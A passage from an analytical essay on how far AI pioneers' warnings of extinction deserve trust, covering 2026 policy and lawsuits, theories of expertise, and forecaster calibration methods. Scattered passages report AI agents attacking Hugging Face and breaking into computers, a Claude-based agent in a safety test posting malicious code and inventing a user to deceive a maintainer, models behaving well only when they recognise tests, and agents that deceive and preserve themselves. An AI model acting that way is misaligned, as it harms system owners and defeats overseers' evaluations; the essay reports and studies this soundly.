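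The letter had some documented influence in Europe. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law published a reply. They distanced themselves from the letter's more alarming claims but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention, and they called for an international summit.

The May statement was a single sentence and asked for no particular measure. It covered the size of the harm, *H* in the earlier calculation, but not what any measure would achieve, *r*, or cost, *C*. This omission made it easy to sign, even for the heads of the companies building the technology. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September and proposed a body for AI modelled on the IPCC.

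Britain's summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is harder to credit to the statement. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it eight days after the statement came out. But he had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis the week before the statement, and his office's account of that meeting mentioned existential threats. The statement may have helped him justify a summit he was already inclined to hold.

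The October 2025 demand was much more specific, and the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it. People who rarely agree did sign, including Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. No government has adopted the proposed ban.

### How Bengio's authority became institutional

At Bletchley, governments agreed to support a regular review of the science of AI safety and asked Bengio to chair it, presumably in part because of his reputation. The resulting International AI Safety Report does not rest on his authority alone. Its mandate is to summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. It makes no policy recommendations.

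The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, is the latest full edition and came out in February. Its citation lists 93 people, with Bengio first and Hinton fortieth. They fall into three main groups: specialists who wrote the text, senior advisers, and a panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The advisers included Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks talk of imminent superintelligence is overblown. Sayash Kapoor, who shares many of Narayanan's views, was one of the writers. The nominated panel could comment on the text but, unlike the IPCC's delegates, had no power to approve it line by line.

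The International AI Safety Report deals with disagreement mainly by describing it, so a minister can learn from it how far other experts agree with Hinton, which an interview with him alone would not show. The first full edition reported that some experts found loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. It did not average these opinions into one probability. The interim report of May 2024 also included an objection from Ireland's representative, who feared that the language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did.

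Max Weber, whose account of charisma helps explain Hinton's appeal, called this kind of change the "routinisation" of charisma, in which followers build offices and procedures so that authority no longer depends on one person. The procedures seem to constrain Bengio. He signed the call to ban superintelligence in October 2025, but the edition of the report he published four months later does not call for a ban. A reader who distrusts his personal opinions therefore has less reason to distrust the report, although as chair he still influences who writes it and what it emphasises.

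Institutional reports can be slow, and governments can ignore them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report warned that some models could tell when they were being tested, which makes tests less reliable. It came out five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it could not cover the attack. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, had begun publishing shorter updates between editions because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. The US government, which had supported the first edition, declined to endorse the 2026 one.

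### The Senate after Hinton's briefing

In the three weeks after Hinton's private briefing on 16 September 2026, senators introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, tried to pass another bill on AI safety, held a hearing on rogue agents and proposed a federal role in testing AI. Much of this work had begun before he spoke, so it was not all a response to the briefing.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had announced their ban by 4 September (Irwin, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 2026). Two days before the briefing, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block dangerous models. The next day, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, senators from opposing parties, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's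 *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

A week after the briefing, Sanders and Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S.* (2026) adds that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Hinton says he wants regulation to steer AI, and the ban goes further than that, which is another reason to doubt that he inspired it.

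The bipartisan talks then stalled. On 29 September, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the lead negotiators, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, expected no committee action before the November election. That same day, Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his own AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson joined AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

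Hawley held his hearing the next day and called for laws that would make companies liable for attacks by their agents. This put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). One witness was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned partly to speak more freely. His *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* gives about a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated their whole research process by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo has no Nobel Prize, so his appearance shows that a scientist does not need Hinton's fame to get a hearing. Unlike a private briefing, public testimony also leaves a record that researchers can later compare with the wording of a bill.

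The most likely example of Hinton's influence is the framework that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published on 7 October, which included federal testing of AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role*, 2026). Hinton had asked for independent evaluators, and he said that senators liked his comparison with drug approval. But he is not a neutral judge of his own briefing, and focus groups that Engagious ran in July already favored government testing. The disclosures about OpenAI's agents would also have given Cantwell a reason to act without Hinton's briefing.

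Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Cantwell is in line to chair the committee where the talks stalled. If a testing law passes next year, the election will probably have mattered more than the briefing.

### Company leaders' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful or unfair business practices. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as the computers that AI agents have broken into. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves, so the groups also say that the threat from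 AI forced them to divert resources from other work.

The warnings in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) come largely from the companies' own leaders. The groups quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Musk's fear of "civilization destruction" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover.

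Hinton asks senators to believe a forecast because he understands the technology. The groups quote leaders such as Altman for a different purpose: they want to show that the companies knew of a danger and carried on. For this, Altman must have meant what he said, but he doesn't have to be a good forecaster. A court can use the leaders' words against their companies, whatever their motives for speaking.

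Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than the groups suggest. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, so it cannot show what the company knew about any product. The groups also write that the companies put "intolerably high odds" on extreme devastation, up to the death of everyone on Earth. Amodei's 25% covers any future that goes very badly, which is much broader than extinction. The recent break-ins by AI agents are stronger evidence, because they have already happened.

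The suit is the clearest case in 2026 of personal warnings having a documented effect, because the plaintiffs quote them as grounds for the order they want. It may also discourage future warnings, since company lawyers now have good reason to advise executives against voicing their fears. Agreeing to slow down carries legal risks too. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) reports that another lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

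## What a pioneer of machine learning is an expert in

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun know as much as anyone about how neural networks learn. An extinction warning depends partly on that knowledge, but it also depends on how companies compete, what governments will do and which laws work, and the three have no special training in those subjects. They also disagree with each other about the technical parts. Knowing who understands neural networks best therefore doesn't settle whether AI might cause extinction.

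### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a specialist field, such as designing a network and getting it to learn. *Interactional expertise* is the ability to discuss a field competently without being able to do its work.

Collins, a sociologist, acquired interactional expertise in physics. In the mid-1990s he began studying the scientists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, and within a few years he could join in their technical conversations. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes a heated argument from 2000 in which he told the director of the American project that experiments on a small prototype had not taught the director enough about noise to build the full-size detectors. In a later test,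 Collins and a physicist each wrote answers to the same questions about gravitational waves. Of nine specialists who compared the answers, seven could not tell which were Collins's and two mistook the physicist for him.

Collins and Evans conclude that someone who spends long enough talking with practitioners can make technical judgements as well as the practitioners can. They call the strongest version of this claim a bold conjecture that may be wrong. They also object to people claiming this interactional expertise without independent evidence, and suggest that it decays when a person stops talking to practitioners.

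Hinton clearly has contributory expertise in the methods by which networks learn. His expertise in the newest models, which companies build in secret with huge teams, is less clear. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on a web forum, argues that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun deserve as much trust as any other deep learning expert but have fallen behind the researchers who build the leading systems. Since leaving Google, Hinton has presumably learned much of what he knows about those systems from conversations with former students and colleagues. By Collins and Evans's account, such conversations can be enough for sound judgement, as long as they continue.

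A computer scientist would have to acquire interactional expertise in economics or arms control much as Collins acquired his. Bengio has had an unusually good opportunity to do so as chair of the International AI Safety Report, though chairing it is not the same as spending years among economists.

A review of one of Collins and Evans's books in American Scientist argues that their scheme works when one specialty is plainly relevant to a problem, but less well when several compete. Many specialties are relevant to human extinction, so it helps to divide the warning into smaller questions.

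### Five questions in one warning

The question closest to a pioneer's own work is how fast AI will become more capable. Hinton or LeCun can explain what limited earlier methods, how researchers got round those limits and which obstacles remain. But progress also depends on money, chips and electricity, which company engineers and economists know more about. According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Hinton said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that AI cleverer than people was closer than he had ever believed.

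A pioneer also knows a good deal about whether AI systems will pursue goals that nobody intended. Engineers train a network rather than writing a goal into it, often by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. Hinton pointed out in Toronto that a system can produce answers people like without having the goals they intended. This follows from how the training works, but people who test the systems are better placed to find out how often the goals go wrong and how badly. Paul Christiano, who helped develop this kind of training at OpenAI and spoke after Hinton, described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code, then invented a user to persuade the software's human maintainer that the code was acceptable.

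A pioneer can report that the field has no proven method for controlling a system that has the wrong goals and is much cleverer than its makers. Romero (2023), in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk*, argues that Hinton is worried because of what he doesn't know, and that journalists had reported his uncertainty as if it were knowledge. That seems right, but his testimony is still useful because he would very probably know if a solution existed, whereas an outsider could easily have missed it. The lack of a proven method does not mean that control will fail. Control may also depend on monitoring, isolating machines and other precautions that computer security specialists understand better.

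A pioneer has some experience but no special expertise in how companies and states will behave. Hinton and LeCun both spent years inside large technology companies. LeCun has described weekly arguments among Meta's leaders over whether to let anyone download its Llama 2 model, which ended when Mark Zuckerberg decided to release it (French Tech Journal, *LLM-pilled*). His account is first-hand evidence of how one company made one decision, but it gives little idea of what China would do if the United States slowed down.

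The choice of policy depends on all these answers, on what a law would achieve and cost, and on how much people would give up for safety. That last question is partly about values, and winning a Turing Award doesn't give a scientist's values more weight than anyone else's.

A rough calculation shows how far technical knowledge can go. Suppose a disaster requires that very capable systems arrive (with probability *a*), that they then pursue unwanted goals (*b*), that people have no effective way to control them (*c*) and that companies or governments use them anyway (*d*). If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of disaster is

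*a* × *b* × *c* × *d*.

Suppose a pioneer knows that *a* is 0.9 but can only place each of the others between 0.2 and 0.8. The result is then between 0.7% and 46%. If she also knows that *b* is 0.5, the range narrows to between 1.8% and 29%. This is useful, but a fairly relaxed person and a very worried one could both still accept her figures.

### Linus Pauling and epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term *epistemic trespassing* to mean judging questions in a field where one lacks the relevant evidence or skills. His first example in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) is Linus Pauling, who used his standing as a double Nobel laureate to promote huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer as well as colds, in a campaign partly funded by vitamin manufacturers. When medical researchers found no such benefit, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

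Pauling understood the vitamin's chemistry very well but lacked skill in testing treatments. In 1976, he and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying cancer patients who took vitamin C had lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients from hospital records. Such a comparison can easily mislead, because the two groups may have differed before treatment. The Mayo Clinic then ran two trials that randomly assigned patients to vitamin C or a placebo, and found no benefit.

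But Pauling was also trespassing when he warned, correctly, about nuclear fallout, a subject that depends on genetics and radiation biology. Many geneticists shared his concern, while the doctors who ran the vitamin trials contradicted his claims about vitamins. Trespassing is thus a reason for lower confidence, but agreement from people who have the missing skills can restore some of it. Ballantyne suspects that answering most important questions requires trespassing, and suggests that people do it with experts from the other fields.

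AI catastrophe raises what Ballantyne calls a "hybridized" question, one that needs evidence or skills from more than one field. His example is what killed the dinosaurs, which geologists, palaeontologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Those fields can examine an extinction that happened, whereas an AI catastrophe has not happened. By Ballantyne's definition, experts need enough evidence and skill to answer their field's questions reliably or responsibly, so there may be no experts on AI catastrophe. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* reaches roughly that conclusion, and contrasts AI with the atomic bomb, whose effects physicists could calculate.

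If so, Hinton, LeCun and the philosophers and economists who answer them are all trespassing, and calling them trespassers doesn't help separate good judges from bad ones. AI safety researchers have studied the question longest, but years of work don't guarantee reliable answers. The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise.

The objection that scientists are speaking outside their field is stronger when they make claims about a narrower question that an established field does study. In April, LeCun (2026) wrote on X that Hinton understood even less than Amodei about how technological revolutions affect jobs. He told people to ignore AI scientists on the subject and listen to economists, and he named five. The following month, Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reported that he had called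 the idea of AI erasing 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". LeCun is an AI scientist himself, so by his rule readers should ignore that judgment too, unless he was passing on what economists say.

Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that a trespasser needs relevant skills and evidence, and also a good sense of whom to defer to and how. LeCun's list of economists partly meets the last of these conditions. But those economists disagree with one another about AI, so deferring to them should have made him less certain.

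One of the three defences that Ballantyne considers for a trespasser is that the other field has nothing relevant to add, which is hard to believe of people who study arms races and regulation. Another is that the trespasser's own evidence is conclusive. But Hinton and LeCun have not persuaded each other with their evidence, even though LeCun can follow every technical step of Hinton's.

The remaining defence is that the trespasser's skills transfer to the new field. Psychologists find that skills transfer best between similar tasks. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, even historians who had studied other countries were better than schoolchildren at interpreting documents about a battle of the American Revolution. In another, researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, applying a familiar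 method where it didn't belong. Hinton's skills should transfer well to an unfamiliar kind of network, but there is much less reason to expect them to transfer to relations between nuclear powers.

Ballantyne doesn't object to people investigating other fields, only to their holding confident opinions about them. This seems to favour Hinton over LeCun, who told Axios flatly that fears of extinction were wrong. Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, but when Huang attacked that figure, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. According to Constantin, Hinton added that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. But his comparison depends on the number, since people board buses every day at a much smaller risk, and knowledge of neural networks cannot establish whether the right figure for AI is 10% or 0.1%.

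### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts often know more than they can explain, so perhaps Hinton's alarm is itself evidence. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition fails, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people whose intuition works remarkably well. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but they report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed.

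Kahneman and Klein concluded that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Both conditions held for the fire commanders Klein studied, who could often sense that a building was about to collapse, and for nurses who recognised dangerous infections in newborn babies before the blood tests came back. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell who would do well. He kept that feeling even after reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

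Kahneman and Klein place long-range political forecasts among the tasks where experience barely helps. To illustrate, they ask how the twentieth century might have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They also stress that a professional can be skilled at some tasks in their field and poor at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking what customers owe and much worse at spotting fraud.

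Training a neural network meets both conditions fairly well. A researcher changes the design and often learns within hours or days whether the error has fallen. Hinton has done this for half a century, so his hunch that a new design will learn deserves respect. Nobody has had such practice at judging whether an AI system will take over the world. There are no past cases, and the outcome depends partly on the kind of politics that Kahneman and Klein thought almost unpredictable. LeCun's feeling that things will be fine has the same weakness. Either man's confidence is little evidence that he is right, because people tend to feel sure when their information forms a consistent story, even if the information is poor.

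Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitions, however, and an explicit argument doesn't have to rest on intuition. Anyone with the background can check Hinton's claim that identical networks can share what they learn. Kahneman and Klein also say that noticing when a case is unlike earlier ones is a mark of real expertise. Hinton's surprise in 2023 at what networks could do may be an example, and it was a good reason to investigate, though it was not a forecast.

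Present AI systems do provide some feedback, so people who test them every week may become good at guessing how agents will misbehave, but this skill might not transfer to much more capable systems. The feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true. AI testers can be misled in a different way if a model recognises a test and behaves well in it, because they may come to trust the model for the wrong reason.

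### The split among the three laureates

If expertise in neural networks were enough to settle how dangerous AI is, the three Turing laureates should agree. LeCun started out in Hinton's group, Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, and all three have read the same literature for decades.

Hinton said in Toronto that his main reason for worry is that a system can be intelligent without wanting what people want. He said there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and he compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. He admitted that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that networks cleverer than people would be a good thing. They had evidently built their expertise over decades without thinking much about control.

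Bengio puts more emphasis on agency, the capacity to make plans and act on them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that present training methods can produce agents that deceive people and try to preserve themselves. It proposes systems that explain and predict instead of acting, which Bengio's LawZero is trying to build. Bengio and Hinton also signed the scientists' letter of October 2026, which calls for a body that would keep a record of failures and set standards for containing models that can hack.

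LeCun agrees that machines will one day match people in every domain. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says there is "no question" about it, but he thinks, for technical reasons, that language models will not get there without several conceptual breakthroughs. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun therefore wants systems that ignore unpredictable detail and learn a "world model", which predicts the results of an action well enough for the system to plan. French Tech Journal reports that he calls people who expect human-level intelligence from larger language models "LLM-pilled".

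The laureates cannot settle this part of the dispute, even though it is about their own subject. LeCun's argument applies only to "pure" language models, which he says do not search for solutions. He grants that companies have built systems that produce many candidate answers and select the best. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were able to work together towards a goal, whether or not a pure language model could.

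LeCun's new company is trying to build the planning systems that he says are missing. If it succeeds, the limits of language models will no longer be a reason for calm. TIME's *Yann LeCun* quotes him saying that there is "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems". Hinton could accept that, since he mostly fears later systems. LeCun's reassurance about later systems must therefore rest on the claim that people will stay in charge.

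LeCun also relies on an analogy. He says scientists will direct AI systems as a professor directs doctoral students, some of whom are cleverer than the professor, and people "will still be their boss". He admits the comparison is imperfect, because a student is supposed to become independent. Students also need their degree and generally share their professor's basic values. Hinton's analogy of a five-year-old and an adult is no better as evidence, because nobody designed the adult to obey the child, whereas engineers at least try to design AI systems that obey people. Both men are experts on neural networks, but neither analogy comes from that expertise.

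LeCun's case against restrictions takes him further from his field, because it relies on history. He told an audience in Paris that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist the printing press, and that anyone who blocks AI because it seems dangerous is a "medieval obscurantist". The history is more mixed, since the Church was also an early customer of the printers, who printed thousands of indulgences for it. The comparison also leaves out risks that the press didn't pose, such as breaking into computers.

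The laureates' split is some evidence that this kind of expertise is not very reliable here. If three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 90% chance of being right, they will disagree 27% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, they will disagree 72% of the time, so a split is about 2.7 times as likely among the less reliable experts. The laureates are not independent, but their common training should have made agreement more likely, so their split is stronger evidence than the calculation suggests. Still, three people are a tiny sample, and the calculation assumes a yes-or-no question, while extinction risk is a matter of degree.

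In the forum discussion *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, one participant argues more modestly for his authority, saying that Hinton's concern is good evidence that the worry isn't silly but much weaker evidence that it is correct. This is about right, and LeCun's dissent likewise shows that a person can understand the technology and remain calm.

### Whether backing neural networks early earns extra trust

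The three laureates backed neural networks when most AI researchers were writing explicit rules for reasoning with symbols. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* gives them extra credit for this because their predictions came true.

The essay then gives the pioneers less credit, because they chose networks partly for resembling the brain. Hinton has said that he thought in biological terms because his father was a biologist. According to the essay, networks probably succeed for another reason: they represent things as very long lists of numbers, which can capture subtle similarities. Backpropagation also has little in common with how brains learn. A reader replied that the brain's abilities may come from equally rich representations, in which case copying the brain was a sensible way to find them.

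The reply is partly right. The brain showed that many simple units together can produce intelligence, which was a good reason to try neural networks before anyone knew why they worked. Hinton also expected learning methods closer to the brain's to work better, and that idea has done less well. He was still developing such a method in 2022. The essay's author adds in the discussion that Hinton began to worry about superintelligence when this work convinced him that backpropagation would beat anything modelled on the brain. He deserves credit for giving up a favourite idea in his seventies, but his warning began with the discovery that he had been wrong about something central to his own field.

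LeCun's foresight was uneven too. For years he argued for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its own data, and today's language models depend on it. He expected it to succeed with video, and told Manyika he was surprised by how well it worked for text, which had not particularly interested him.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all bet early on neural networks, but they disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. Even if that bet deserves a lot of credit, we can't use it to decide which of them to believe.

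## How the calibration of expert judgement is measured

A scientist's prizes and early successes are only indirect evidence about how good their forecasts are. A more direct test is to collect many forecasts stated as probabilities and compare them with what happened. Researchers have done this with experts on politics, volcanoes, food poisoning and much else, and found that most were overconfident. Reputation is a poor guide to which experts are the exceptions. Nobody can test Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this way, but researchers can test some of the forecasts that lead up to it.

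### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Weather forecasters do well by this standard. *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits* (Metaxas and Leigh, 2013) reports that it rains about 30% of the time when forecasters give a 30% chance of showers.

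A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Good forecasts also need *discrimination*, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose a second forecaster says 90% on 20 of those days, and it rains on 18 of them. On the other 80 days he says 15%, and it rains on 12. He is just as well calibrated, and his forecasts better distinguish wet days from dry ones.

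The *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the probability given to each event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. In the rainy town, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21 and her rival scores 0.12.

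Now take an expert who says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time. Her error is 0.1 when the event happens and 0.9 when it doesn't, so her score is

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

If she had said 70%, it would have been

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

She knows something about these events, but she is so overconfident that her score is no better than that of someone who says 50% every time. In general, a forecaster who says *f* about events that happen with frequency *p* can expect a score of (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The term (*f* − *p*)² is the penalty for poor calibration. It is zero when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by saying what they believe.

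The score means little for a single event, because only a long series of forecasts can separate skill from luck. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 election, while the most overconfident went up to 95% or 98%. When she lost, a forecast of 70% scored 0.49 and one of 98% scored 0.96. Someone who had given her 10% for no good reason would have done better than both, with a score of 0.01.

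### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock spent two decades collecting such a series and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Metaxas and Leigh, he gathered 27,450 judgements from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism, and promised them anonymity. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. According to Jason Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, the experts rated the likelihood of each answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

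Tetlock compared the experts with some simple rules. One, which he called the chimp, gave every outcome the same probability. The experts discriminated better than the chimp, which cannot discriminate at all, but their calibration was worse. On the two measures combined, they were only slightly ahead. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, reports that the experts did better than undergraduates and about as well as professionals answering questions outside their own subject. Formal statistical models beat them easily. The experts' most common mistake was to give too much probability to change and too little to the status quo.

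Some experts did consistently better than others. Tetlock called the better ones *foxes*, because they drew on many ideas and readily admitted exceptions, and the worse ones *hedgehogs*, because they explained everything with one big idea. When events proved them wrong, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find too easy. He thought the results showed that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, not that they are wrong about the settled parts of their subject. This is a fair defence of experts in general, but it does not extend to forecasts of an AI catastrophe, which is as controversial a question as any that Tetlock asked.

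### Fame and overconfidence

Tetlock also found that experts in demand "were more overconfident" than their obscure colleagues, a line Menand quoted in *Everybody's an Expert*, his *New Yorker* review. A Marquette University Law School page overstates this finding when it calls fame the only consistent predictor of accuracy and says that more famous experts did worse. Being a fox or a hedgehog also predicted accuracy, and the quoted line is about overconfidence, not overall accuracy. Overconfidence worsens a Brier score, but a famous expert could make up for it by being good at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

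The link is also moderate. In the book, experts who tended to weigh both sides of a question were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and received less media attention (0.28). The second correlation means that this habit accounts for about 8% of the variation in media attention, so many famous experts must have it too.

Tetlock suggests that the cause runs in both directions. Overconfident experts are more quotable, so reporters call them more often, and they may also seek attention. In a newspaper column, he adds that the media rarely punish experts for being wrong, because nobody tracks their accuracy. The worst offenders between 1985 and 2005 were "doomsters", who gave an average probability of 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time, and "boomsters", who gave 65% to rosy ones that came true 15% of the time. If every doomster forecast had been exactly 70%, their Brier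 score would have been about 0.44, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Some of this may be a selection effect, because if Tetlock identified the doomsters by their extreme forecasts, they were bound to look bad on average.

Tetlock's finding on fame is plausible, but later studies of pundits have neither confirmed nor refuted it. Students at Hamilton College checked the predictions of 26 prominent American commentators and found that most were about as accurate as a coin toss. Metaxas and Leigh reviewed 32 hours of Australian political television and found only 20 predictions specific enough to test, of which 13 were right. Everyone in these samples was already in the media, so neither study could compare famous experts with unknown ones. Metaxas and Leigh also point out that outsiders cannot check how Tetlock sorted his experts into foxes and hedgehogs, because the experts were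 anonymous.

There is better evidence that audiences give fame more weight than accuracy justifies. In *Investor Reaction to Celebrity Analysts*, Bonner, Hugon and Walther (2007) found that investors reacted more strongly when a stock analyst with more media coverage revised an earnings forecast, even after accounting for the analyst's accuracy.

Hinton doesn't fit the hedgehog type very well. He has one big idea, that intelligence need not come with good intentions, but he hedges his forecasts and publicly changed his mind in 2023. A correlation across 284 political experts is also weak evidence about one computer scientist, though it does mean that his fame is no evidence of good calibration.

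### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to measure experts' calibration before relying on them. Engineers, health agencies and volcanologists use his *classical model* when they need a number that existing data can't supply, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how it works. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer about ten or more *seed questions* from their own field. The organisers know the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

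In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts answered a seed question about how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, and the experts' middle estimates averaged 533.

The organisers then give each expert two scores. *Statistical accuracy* is the probability that an expert with sound ranges would do at least as badly. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten seed questions and the truth falls outside two of them. If the ranges were sound, two or more misses would happen about 26% of the time, so two misses are no cause for concern. Seven or more would happen about once in 110,000 times, so an expert with seven misses is almost certainly overconfident. Cooke's actual test also checks how often the truth falls above or below the middle estimate.

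The *information* score is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving enormous ones. An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, and anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight. If one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, and another scores 0.05 and 2, the products are 0.5 and 0.1, so the first gets five times the weight of the second despite giving wider ranges.

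Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. To see whether the differences between experts were due to luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, when only two or three would be expected by luck alone.

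They also set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies on a score that combines accuracy and information. Equal weights did slightly better on accuracy alone (0.54 against 0.43), but performance weights scored better overall because they gave narrower ranges. Someone might reasonably prefer equal weights for a decision about a possible catastrophe, where the worst mistake is to leave the truth out of the range.

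Most of the improvement in single-number estimates also came from asking experts how uncertain they were and using their answers, rather than from the weights. Averaging the experts' best guesses gave a typical error 65% larger than Cooke's best method, and 46% larger than combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. The error from combining the ranges with equal weights was about 13% larger than with Cooke's best method.

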